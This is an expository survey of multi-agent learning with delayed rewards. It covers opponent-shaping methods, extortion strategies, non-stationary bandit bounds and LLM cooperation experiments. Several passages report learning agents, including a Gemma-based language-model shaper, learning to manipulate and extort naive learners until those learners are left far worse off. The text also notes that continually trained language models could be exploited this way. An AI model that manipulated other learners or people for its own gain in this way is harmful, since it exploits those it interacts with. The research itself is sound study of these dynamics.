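An opponent that reacts to the learner only through the timing of rewards can force regret of order $T^{2/3}$, even if the rewards themselves are fixed in advance. The proof reuses the wandering rewards of Dekel and colleagues, in which one action is better by $\varepsilon$. It replaces their penalty for switching actions with a reserve of withheld reward, never more than a quarter of a point. Each time the learner plays the better action, the opponent adds the extra $\varepsilon$ to the reserve, so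 all actions look the same. The learner can notice a difference only when the reserve reaches its limit and the opponent has to change what it shows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes at least 23 plays of the better action. The learner therefore gets few clues, all of them weak, and may still be unable to tell which action is better after a million rounds.

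## Learning to influence how other agents learn

When agent 2 is learning, agent 1's actions in one game change agent 2's next policy update. The updated policy affects every later game, so an action's reward may arrive many games later. Policy regret includes these delayed rewards in principle, but the guarantees for opponents with short memories do not cover them.

In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Agent 2 is a naive learner, which means it treats agent 1 as a fixed part of its environment. It updates its policy after each ten-round game. If agent 1 always defects, agent 2 loses a point whenever it cooperates, so it learns to defect and both earn nothing. If agent 1 plays tit-for-tat, agent 2 earns 10 per game by always cooperating and only 2 by always defecting,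 so its updates push it towards cooperation. With tit-for-tat, agent 1 loses 1 point per game while agent 2 still defects, but earns 10 per game once agent 2 cooperates. If agent 1 credits its actions only with rewards from the same game, it counts the early loss but misses the gain those actions produce in later games.

### The other agent's update as part of the environment

Call each game an episode and write $\pi^2_e$ for agent 2's policy in episode $e$. Agent 1's task over $M$ episodes is then

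$$\max \sum_{e=1}^{M} J^1(\pi^1, \pi^2_e), \qquad \pi^2_{e+1} = U(\pi^2_e, \text{games played in episode } e),$$

where $U$ is agent 2's learning rule. As long as $U$ stays the same, this is an ordinary single-agent problem in which agent 2's policy is part of the state. Agent 2 still changes, but in a regular way that agent 1 can learn. The price is a longer horizon, since twenty episodes of ten rounds become one task of 200 rounds.

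Agent 1 usually cannot see agent 2's policy and has to infer it from behaviour. If agent 2 cooperated in one round out of ten in the first episode and in six out of ten in the fifth, it is learning to cooperate, but only a history that spans episodes shows this. A policy that forgets everything between episodes can still influence agent 2, as tit-for-tat does. It cannot time its moves by how far agent 2 has come. (Long histories also have a cost, because they can make cooperation harder to sustain.)

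### Looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed the first method of this kind, LOLA. A LOLA agent does not maximise its reward against agent 2's present policy. It imagines that agent 2 takes one naive learning step of size $\eta$ and maximises the reward it would earn afterwards. This adds a term to agent 1's policy update:

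$$\eta\,\big(\nabla_2 J^1\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_1 \nabla_2 J^2.$$

The factor $\nabla_2 J^1$ measures how agent 1's reward changes as agent 2's policy changes, and $\nabla_1 \nabla_2 J^2$ measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction of agent 2's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 gains when agent 2 cooperates more, and punishing defection turns agent 2's learning towards cooperation. The term containing these two factors therefore pushes agent 1 towards punishing defection and rewarding cooperation. The correction term in the Manitokan task uses a similar second derivative.

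Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the same prisoner's dilemma, but with 2 subtracted from every payoff. The averages below have the 2 added back. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94. The LOLA agents' play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 and the naive learner 0.46, both far more than two naive learners earned together. In repeated Matching Pennies, LOLA agents played the equilibrium 99% of the time and naive learners never did.

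In a harder test, the Coin Game, two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to estimate the other agent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

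LOLA looks only about one step ahead, requires the other agent's learning rule, and relies on second derivatives that are noisy when estimated from play. Its assumptions are also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the result "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to steer the other without having to adapt in return.

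### Choosing a policy for each episode

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) avoids these limits by replacing the calculation with trial and error. Its method, M-FOS, defines a larger game in which each step is a whole episode. An outer policy receives the two agents' latest policies, chooses agent 1's policy for the next episode, and gets that episode's total reward. A standard reinforcement-learning method can train the outer policy over 100 episodes without second derivatives or a model of how agent 2 learns.

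Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS discovered a form of extortion that William Press and Freeman Dyson had first described in 2012. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists this among results that surprised the researchers who obtained them. In one such strategy, agent 1 cooperates with probability 5/7 after agent 2 cooperates and always defects after agent 2 defects. If agent 2 always cooperates, agent 1 earns an average of 9/7 (about 1.29) per round and agent 2 earns 3/7 (about 0.43). If agent 2 always defects, both soon earn 0. Agent 2 therefore does best by always cooperating, although agent 1 gains three times as much from that cooperation. Raising the probability from 5/7 to 1 turns this strategy into tit-for-tat.

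Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS agents against each other. Each agent began by playing only naive learners and then met other M-FOS agents more and more often. These pairs learned to reciprocate and scored higher than pairs of LOLA agents.

### Which later rewards an action earns

Naive learners usually play a batch of games in parallel and average the results before updating, because a single game is too noisy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) notes that M-FOS also averages over such a batch, although the original M-FOS paper does not discuss it. How this averaging is done determines whether an agent learns to influence others at all.

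Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derive the correct rule, which they call COALA-PG. One recurrent network plays all the episodes and remembers them, so there is no separate outer policy. Suppose the naive learner updates from $B$ parallel games. For an action in game $b$, let $R^b_{\text{now}}$ be what agent 1 earns in that game from the action to the end of the episode, and let $R^{b'}_{\text{later}}$ be what it earns in game $b'$ over all later episodes. COALA-PG gives the action the credit

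$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(R^{b}_{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R^{b'}_{\text{later}}\Big)$$

and adds up the resulting updates over every action in every game.

The formula credits an action only with rewards it can affect. Until the episode ends, agent 2's policy is fixed and the games run separately, so an action can change rewards only in its own game. Including the other games' rewards from that episode would only add noise. At the end of the episode, agent 2 updates from all the games together and uses the new policy in all of them. The action can now affect every game, so its credit includes later rewards from the whole batch. The factor $1/B$ appears because agent 1 maximises its average reward per game.

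Suppose a batch has 16 games, and a conciliatory move in one of them loses agent 1 one point in that game. The move makes up a sixteenth of the evidence behind agent 2's update, which then brings agent 1 an extra quarter of a point in each of the 16 games. The move's true effect is $-1 + 16 \times 0.25 = +3$ points. An agent that ignores the batch counts only the game in which it made the move, estimates the effect as $-1 + 0.25 = -0.75$, and learns to avoid the move.

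M-FOS makes the same error in another way. Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed its update rule from the published code and found that the rule averages later rewards over the batch but gives current rewards full weight, which again yields $-0.75$. In both cases the later benefit counts for a sixteenth of what it should, and this fraction shrinks as the batch grows. Crediting the whole batch also makes the benefit easier to detect, because across 16 games the signal is 16 times as large while independent noise grows only fourfold.

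When agent 1 faces another COALA-PG agent, that agent does not update between episodes, so the parallel games do not influence one another. Each action is therefore credited only with rewards from its own game.

### Tests on two games

Meulemans and colleagues first used a prisoner's dilemma with 16 parallel games, each lasting 20 episodes of ten rounds, and trained agents with five random seeds. Agents trained only against naive learners learned to extort them. They defected little in the early episodes, which taught the naive learners to cooperate, and exploited that cooperation towards the end. M-FOS agents and agents that ignored the batch both defected from the start and earned much less.

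In the next experiment, four agents trained in a mixed group, in which each agent met a naive learner three times out of four and otherwise met one of the other three agents. Agents were not told which kind they were facing. The COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other while extorting the naive learners. Agents trained with either of the other two rules in the same setting ended in mutual defection, as did COALA-PG agents once the naive learners were removed. When COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained together, each earned about 0.85 per round, compared with 1 for full cooperation.

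These comparisons are fair to the learning rules because all agents used the same network design and the same search for settings. They are weaker evidence about M-FOS as first published, which reached cooperation in this game using simple policies and exactly calculated rewards.

The harder game, CleanUp-lite, takes place on a grid of five rows and four columns, with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. In each round, dirt appears in the river with probability 0.35. Apples, worth one point each, grow with probability $1 - P/3$ when $P$ river cells are dirty, and not at all when three or more are. Either agent can clean the river, but both can harvest, so each would prefer that the other clean. An agent can also zap a nearby agent, and a successful shot freezes the target for five rounds.

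In the test against naive learners, agent 1 had 100 episodes of 64 rounds to influence them, and the learners updated from 32 parallel games. The COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the other rules. Their naive partners zapped less and did more of the cleaning, yet also earned more than they did alongside the other agents. In a mixed group, COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly among themselves and zapped each other less. These results extend the finding beyond a two-action game, but only to a small grid with two players.

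### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Agents that learned to extort can learn to cooperate when they meet because each gains by becoming more generous, whether or not the other does. When two players both follow the 5/7 strategy, starting from a round of mutual cooperation, one of them eventually defects, the other retaliates, and they end in permanent mutual defection after earning 3.5 points each on average. If only one player changes to tit-for-tat, it earns 5 points before cooperation breaks down, and the other earns 8. If both change, each earns a point per round for as long as they play.

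The pressure towards cooperation only works on agents that already reciprocate. Cooperating with a player who always defects lowers an agent's reward, so two players who always defect have no reason to change. Naive learners give them a reason, because a defector who starts rewarding cooperation can teach naive learners to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this in a version of the game where they could calculate rewards exactly. Over 32 runs, groups of learning-aware agents reached cooperation when they included naive learners and otherwise kept defecting.

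The same reasoning explains why LOLA agents cooperate even without naive learners in the group. Each LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's policy. After a few simulated updates, the learner's policy is still close to the real opponent's, so the agent in effect plays against another extortionist. After 20 updates, the two policies are far apart, each agent tries to extort its simulated learner, and both agents' rewards collapse.

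### Adapting within a single game

All of this relies on dividing agents into those that update often and those that update rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, dropped this division and used ordinary reinforcement learning with no model of how the other agent learns. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Each agent had to infer from the moves alone what kind of opponent it faced.

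Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds. They did so with both a standard policy-gradient method, A2C, and a new method, PPI, which uses a network to predict the rest of the game and favours moves with better predicted results. In separate tests, Weis and colleagues told agents whom they were facing and removed the fixed strategies. The learning agents ended in mutual defection in both cases.

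Their explanation is a chain of three steps, and they tested each one separately:

1. Varied opponents teach an agent to adapt within a game. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify each one and find the best reply to it as the game went on. This is in-context learning, since its weights did not change.
2. An agent that adapts invites extortion. Weis and colleagues froze the agent from step 1 and trained a newcomer against it, and the newcomer learned to extort it.
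3. Mutual extortion turns into cooperation. Two agents that began as extortionists pushed each other towards cooperation, first within games and then through their weight updates.

The evidence is strongest for the first step. In the second, the PPI newcomer earned about 0.9 per round, more than its victim but less than the 1 it would have earned under full cooperation. The A2C newcomer earned about 1.25, but Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated trick that worked on its particular opponent, which would make this result a weaker example of extortion. The third step held for PPI. With A2C, over five seeds, pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection.

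It is harder to establish whether this chain produces cooperation in the mixed group. Snapshots from early in the mixed training do show agents trying to extort each other at the start of a game. But the two removals are less independent than they look, because an agent that knows it is facing a learner can keep a separate policy for learners and train it only against them, much as if the fixed strategies were absent. Both results would also fit the simpler explanation that the fixed strategies matter because some of them punish defection, which keeps agents reciprocating. For PPI, removing the fixed strategies also meant that the network first trained on random moves instead of the original games.

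The length of the games raises a further doubt. If two players know that a game ends after round 100, their best move in that round is to defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Weis and colleagues consider their networks small enough to treat 100 rounds as an endless game, but more capable agents may not treat it that way.

### Language models that shape each other

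*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the idea to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, and each move was a single token. One copy was a naive learner that updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of each outcome across those episodes. The table gives average rewards per round after training, over five seeds for the shaper and five or ten for the pairs of naive learners.

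| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | -0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's reward for mutual cooperation doubled | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A fixed extortion strategy could earn at most 3.67, because its victim could get at least 1 by defecting. The shaper earned more by changing its behaviour over time. It cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then lowered it slowly until it was defecting almost constantly while the opponent still cooperated. This left the opponent far worse off than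 if it had never cooperated.

The extra information in the shaper's prompt does not explain the result. A naive learner that received a similar count within each episode still ended in mutual defection. In Chicken, where two drivers each swerve or go straight, that learner seemed to gain an advantage, but the advantage reversed when Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the tokens for the opponent's moves.

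### Cost, scale and slower learners

Learning to shape another agent takes many complete runs of that agent's learning. For the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues used 128 opponents, 16 parallel games and 200 rounds per game in each update, or 409,600 rounds. Training took 3,000 updates, or about 1.2 billion rounds, for a game with two actions. Their test against naive learners in CleanUp-lite used 256 times as many rounds per update.

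Longer horizons also make rewards harder to predict. The language-model shaper had to estimate the return from up to 100 rounds, and its early errors obscured which moves were good. Sometimes it learned to produce illegal moves because these made the return easier to predict. Garcia Segura and colleagues fixed this by giving prediction errors much less weight, tuning this and other settings separately for each game.

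Advantage Alignment takes less computation because it needs no simulated updates. It makes an agent more likely to choose actions that benefit the others when its own recent rewards have been better than expected, and less likely to do so when they have been worse. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) applied the method to a simulation of climate investment with five companies and three investors. Its agents reached higher total wealth than agents trained with PPO, a standard method, while spending much less on preventing climate damage. However, the simulation did not pose a real conflict between private and common interest until Duque and colleagues made that spending 70 times as effective as in the original.

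In all these experiments, the agent that can observe others learning without having its own learning observed has the advantage. Meulemans and colleagues chose not to test COALA-PG against LOLA for this reason. A COALA-PG agent would repeatedly meet a fresh LOLA agent and learn how it learns, while no LOLA agent would ever see COALA-PG update, so they expect that COALA-PG would extort LOLA just as it extorts naive learners. The effect on naive learners varies. They gained from their partners' influence in CleanUp-lite but lost almost everything in the language-model prisoner's dilemma. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that a language model that continues to train on its interactions could be exploited in the same way, even by an opponent that knows nothing about how it works.

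## How much history to use when other agents keep changing

When rewards arrive late and depend on many agents, an agent needs a long record, because each reward is only weak evidence about any single choice. But if the other agents are also learning, the older part of the record reflects policies they no longer use. The agent therefore has to decide how much of its history to learn from.

### The best window

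Suppose an agent estimates the current mean reward of one action by averaging the $w$ most recent rewards it has, the newest of which is $d$ rounds old. Single rewards vary around the mean with standard deviation $s$, and the mean moves by $v$ per round as other agents learn.

Averaging reduces the noise to $s/\sqrt{w}$. But the rewards in the window are about $d + w/2$ rounds old on average, and the true value has moved on since. If the drift always goes the same way, which is the worst case, the error is about

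$$v\left(d + \frac{w}{2}\right) + \frac{s}{\sqrt{w}}.$$

Adding one more round to the window raises the first term by $v/2$ and lowers the second by about $s/(2w^{3/2})$. These balance when

$$w = \left(\frac{s}{v}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $v = 0.001$, the best window is 100 rounds.

| Window $w$ | Error from drift within the window | Error from noise | Total, no delay | Total, delay of 100 |
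|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.316 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The best window does not depend on the delay $d$. A delay of 100 rounds adds $vd = 0.1$ to the error whatever the window. If the other agents drift at an eighth of the speed, the error from the delay falls to an eighth, while the rest of the error only halves.

Sharing a reward raises $s$. If each teammate adds a random amount with variance 1, then $s = \sqrt{N-1}$. With 100 agents and the same drift, the best window grows to about 460 rounds and the error without delay grows to 0.69. More learning teammates would usually also mean faster drift, which shortens the best window and increases the error further.

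An agent can try to compensate for the delay by extrapolating, as optimistic learners do. With a delay of 100, fitting a straight line to the last 400 rewards and extending it to the present gives a typical error of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for the best plain average. This works only if the drift stays steady. If the drift reverses just after the newest reward, the forecast is off by a further 0.2.

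### Forgetting on a schedule

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort responses to changing agents into five groups. An agent can ignore the change, forget old data, prepare for one particular type of opponent, learn a model of the opponent's behavior, or reason about how the opponent reasons about it. In the example, ignoring the change is sensible for the first 100 rounds, while the record is shorter than the best window.

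Theorists judge agents that forget by dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a benchmark that picks the best action in every round. External regret, which compares it with the best fixed action, can be too lenient. If one action gives a reward of 1 in the first half of the game and 0 in the second, and another does the reverse, the best fixed action gets half of the available reward.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the actions' average rewards change in any pattern, as long as the largest changes in each round add up to at most $V$. They show that the best possible dynamic regret is of order

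$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

up to a factor that is logarithmic in the number of actions. The window calculation leads to the same rate. Steady drift means $v = V/T$, and the smallest error without delay is proportional to $v^{1/3}$. An agent that spreads its trials over $K$ actions has only $1/K$ as many rewards for each, which raises the error to order $(KV/T)^{1/3}$ per round. Over $T$ rounds this adds up to $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

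Their algorithm runs EXP3 and restarts it from scratch at regular intervals. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and $V = 10$ (the example's drift of 0.001 per round), it restarts about every 285 rounds. Its regret is of order 2,150, compared with 316 when rewards do not drift.

No method can do much better, because drift can make old knowledge useless. The proof divides the game into blocks of about 215 rounds. In each block, one action chosen at random gives about 0.2 more reward than the others. A learner can barely identify that action before the block ends and the best action is drawn again.

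Besbes and colleagues also simulated two actions whose rewards rose and fell in waves. With a fixed total drift and up to 40,000 rounds, regret grew like $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. When the total drift grew like $\sqrt{T}$, the exponent was 0.92 instead of the predicted 0.83, so the formula may somewhat underestimate how fast regret grows at these lengths.

Discarding old feedback hurts a learner more when feedback is delayed. *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that picks from a continuous range and finds out only after a delay how a slight change to its choice would have affected its result. Its dynamic regret, measured against a sequence of choices that can change over time, is at most of order $\sqrt{\bar{d}\,T(P+1)}$, where $\bar{d}$ is the average delay, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $P$ is the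 total distance that the comparison sequence moves. With $P = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$, this expression is about 330 for an average delay of one round and 3,300 for an average delay of 100.

### Not knowing how fast the others change

The best restart interval depends on the total drift $V$, which an agent seldom knows. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) uses a sliding window for actions that share features. If the agent knows $V$, its regret grows like $(V+1)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the best possible rate. If not, a second bandit algorithm chooses the window by trial and error, and the guarantee weakens to $(V+1)^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. Over a million rounds with $V = 10$, these rates give about 22,000 and 58,000, ignoring the number of features.

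Drift is costly even without noise, as Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows. If $Q$ limits the total variance of the rewards and $V$ is at least 1, the best possible regret is of order

$$K + \sqrt{KQ} + (KQVT)^{1/3} + \sqrt{KVT},$$

up to one logarithmic factor and never more than $T$. The last term is the cost of checking actions that may have improved since the learner last tried them, and it does not depend on noise. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds, $V = 10$ and the largest possible noise, the sum is about 2,500. Removing all the noise still leaves about 1,000.

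A learner can easily miss changes in other agents' behavior. Suppose that agent 2 in the opening example copies agent 1 for 500 rounds and then always chooses 0. If agent 1 has learned to choose 0, it earns nothing before or after the change. Choosing 1 would now earn a point each time, but agent 1 can't learn this from its rewards while it keeps choosing 0.

Zhang calculates what it costs to guard against such a change. Rewards are noiseless, and one neglected action may improve by a known amount $g$ at an unknown time. If the learner is willing to lose $r$ points on checks in a game where nothing changes, its regret in the worst game with one improvement is of order

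$$g\sqrt{(K-1)T} + \frac{g^2(K-1)T}{r + g(K-1)},$$

and at most $gT$. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and $g = \tfrac{1}{2}$, a learner that spends 10 points on checks can lose about 1,700 and one that spends 100 can lose about 365. These figures ignore constants.

### Detecting a change

An agent could keep its whole history until something changes, then start a new one. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) tests this idea on a team of two agents. The speaker sees the target's color and sends a message, which the listener uses to move to the right landmark. The agents trained for 40,000 episodes. Halfway through, the researchers either gave the landmarks new colors or moved the reward to a different landmark.

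The detector uses only the team's total reward per episode. It averages the last eight episodes, measures how sharply that average is changing, and runs a statistical test of whether recent changes differ from earlier ones. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared it with two simpler versions, one that tests the smoothed rewards directly and one that tests the raw rewards. The table gives averages over three runs.

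| Detector | Change | Episodes until alarm | False alarms before the change | Repeated alarms afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Reward | 251 | 11 | 11 |
| Full method | Colors | 262 | 8 | 10 |
| Smoothed rewards | Reward | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Smoothed rewards | Colors | 52 | 300 | 296 |
| Raw rewards | Reward | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Raw rewards | Colors | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 | 0 |

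The smoothed version raised an alarm soonest after the change, but it had also raised one about every 67 episodes before the change. Random alarms at that rate would produce one within about 67 episodes of the change, so its speed isn't evidence that it detected anything. The full method gave a false alarm only about every 2,000 episodes, so an alarm about 250 episodes after the change is probably a response to it.

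Even so, a team that restarted at every alarm would have thrown away its learning about ten times before the real change. Both changes were sudden and came from the environment, so the test did not cover teammates that change a little with every update, where there is no clear moment of change to detect.

### Modelling the other agent

Forgetting and restarting both discard data that may still be useful. In the opening example, agent 2 changes but the reward formula stays the same. When agent 2 copied for 500 rounds and then always chose 1, pooling all the rounds gave agent 1 a wrong estimate.

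Suppose agent 1 also records agent 2's choices and fits $r_t = a\,x_{t-2} + b\,y_{t-1}$. In the first half, the two choices always match, so agent 1 can learn only that $a + b = -1$. In the second half, agent 2's choice is constant, so comparing the rewards that follow agent 1's different choices gives $a = 1$, and therefore $b = -2$. The change in agent 2's behavior distorted the pooled average, but it also lets agent 1 separate the two effects.

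Agent 1 can then keep its old data about the reward and needs recent data only about agent 2. To do this, it must see agent 2's choices and know roughly what form the reward takes. If agent 2 is learning, agent 1's model of it still goes out of date unless the model includes how agent 2 learns.

### When the best reply depends on the past

An agent that faces changing opponents may need to use the history of the current game even if the state fully describes the environment. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) gives an example with one state and two steps. Player 2 picks 1 or 2 at random in the first step and repeats that choice in the second. Player 1 earns ½ if player 2's first choice is 1, and another ½ for matching player 2's choice in the second step.

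A policy that depends only on the current state matches half the time and earns ½ on average. If the policy also uses its first reward, which can be used to predict what player 2 will do next, it always matches after that and earns ¾ on average. The same is true if player 2 uses no memory but always plays 1 in some games and always plays 2 in others, as a learner might after an update, because player 1 can tell from its first reward which version it is playing against.

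Allowing policies to use history greatly increases the number of possible policies. In a game with ten states, two actions and ten steps, a policy based on the current state has to specify 100 choices, one for each state at each step, while a policy based on the whole history has to specify more than $20^9$, or about 500 billion.

When agents learn independently in games with a single state, simple, fast methods let every agent keep its external regret growing more slowly than $T$. Foster and colleagues show that in Markov games, no efficient method can guarantee this for every agent once the comparison includes policies that use history. The result holds for three players, even if one program controls all of them and knows the whole game. It assumes that computing Nash equilibria is hard, which is widely believed. If the game is unknown, no such assumption is needed, and the number of trials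 required grows exponentially with the number of players.

The proof uses the same kind of inference as the two-step example. Over a long enough game, a player can work out from its opponents' early moves which of their past policies they are using and exploit it. The agents can prevent this only if their policies are already close to a Nash equilibrium, so a method that kept everyone's regret low would also be an efficient way to find one.

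This is consistent with the earlier guarantees for agents that reach a coarse correlated equilibrium in Markov games, because those agents need a shared random signal to play the equilibrium and may have high regret while learning. Regret can also stay low when measured only against policies based on the current state, but in the two-step game all of those policies earn ½. The hardness result applies to the worst-case game, and some classes of games may be much easier.

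### Remembering and crediting

A longer record is not enough for an agent to work out which action earned a reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines memory and credit assignment separately. The memory length of a policy is the number of recent observations that its choices depend on. The credit assignment length is the number of steps before the best action has led to more total reward than any worse action would have.

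In case A of the opening example, agent 1 needs no memory to act well, since it should always choose 0. Its credit assignment length is three, because a choice affects the reward two rounds later. In the two-step game, by contrast, player 1 must remember its first reward, but the reward for matching is immediate.

Ni and colleagues built two versions of a maze with a long corridor and a fork at the end. The first tests only memory. The agent sees at the start which way to turn, and a small penalty for falling behind gives it immediate feedback on each step. In the second, the agent must first take a detour to learn which way to turn, and the detour pays off only at the end. Transformers solved the memory version even when the clue was 1,500 steps old, but they were no better than an older type of network at long-term credit assignment.

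In the shaping experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, all the agents had the same long memory, but only those that credited later rewards correctly learned to cooperate.

Credit assignment also limits how much history an agent can discard. A record shorter than the delay between a choice and its effect never contains both. If the effect takes 200 rounds to arrive and the other agents' policies change completely every 100, any window long enough to contain both the choice and its effect also contains data from outdated policies.

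### Language models with longer memories

Language-model agents usually adapt by reading a record of past events in their input. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the length of that record affects cooperation. Seven models each played four games against copies of themselves for 500 rounds: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a game in which players contribute to a common fund, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. The models saw between 0 and 80 past rounds and knew that another round would follow with 99% probability. The researchers ran each setting three times.

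In 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game, a longer record led to less cooperation. The table shows some of the rates.

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, common fund | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
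| Mistral-7B, trust | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some of the 18 changes were small, such as Mistral-7B's three-point fall in the trust game, but in 15 of them cooperation fell by more than 20 points between 2 and 80 visible rounds. Having no memory was usually worse than having a short one, because players that cannot see past moves cannot reward cooperation.

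Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that the players then remember both for as long as their record lasts. Unlike in the window calculation, where drift makes old data out of date, the old record here is still relevant, because the other player is reading the same record and will probably defect again. Each player's long memory helps make the other's expectation of defection correct.

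Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the record matters or only its length. They kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. When only the last two rounds were genuine, cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma-3-12B, but only from 3.4% to 36.3% for GPT-OSS-20B. With 40 genuine rounds, most of the gain disappeared.

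Length alone therefore cannot explain the collapse. But the test does not measure the effect of forgetting, because it gave the models false evidence that their partner was trustworthy. Three of the five models cooperated far more with this invented record than with a real two-round record, and the other two cooperated about eight points more. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when the invented rounds were all cooperative, but 3.1% of the time when they also included defections.

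Liu and colleagues also counted words in 378,000 pieces of the models' written reasoning. Words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common as the record grew, while words about cooperation became rarer. To test whether this was a cause, they trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning about the common fund, chosen because they looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose in all four games, including the three that were not in the training data:

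| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Common fund | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust | 34.8% | 100% |

The result is hard to interpret because the model may simply have learned to always cooperate. Liu and colleagues did not select the examples by the action chosen, but 98% of the forward-looking reasoning ended in cooperation. Always cooperating would score just as well against copies of the model, but a player that defects could exploit it.

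Asking models to reason before choosing often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in the trust game 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. This result comes from a comparison that selects, for each model, the game where reasoning did the most harm. By contrast, in the common-fund game, Gemma-3-12B never cooperated without reasoning and cooperated about half the time with it. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

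### Old records that become useful again

The models in these games rely on in-context learning. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) reviews work on such agents in changing environments. More context usually provides more evidence in a fixed environment, but in a changing one the same passage can be useful, then misleading, then useful again if the old conditions return. Adaptation depends on which parts of the record reach the model and how much weight it gives them.

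Every method that only discards old data has trouble when earlier conditions return. Suppose another agent switches between two policies every 500 rounds, and each switch changes the average reward of an action by 1, with noise of $s = 1$. A sliding window of 100 rounds needs up to 100 rounds after each switch to clear the old data. An agent with a labelled record of both policies only has to identify the current one, which it can do from 16 rewards with about a 2% chance of error. It can then use everything it learned last time. Any delay in the rewards lengthens both waits.

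Run and Ding argue that neither average reward nor success on new tasks can show whether a model judges correctly which parts of its history still apply. They propose measuring how quickly an agent recovers after a change, how much outdated context harms it, and whether it reuses old context when earlier conditions return. Many current evaluations instead test performance on unseen tasks or improvement with longer prompts, so there is little evidence yet on how well models make this judgment.

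## People and language models in a supply chain with delays

In a supply chain, feedback comes late and other agents keep reacting. A firm that orders too much finds out weeks later, when the goods arrive, and by then its suppliers and customers have changed their own orders. The Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, models this with four players. Researchers have watched people play it for decades, and several groups have recently had language models play it.

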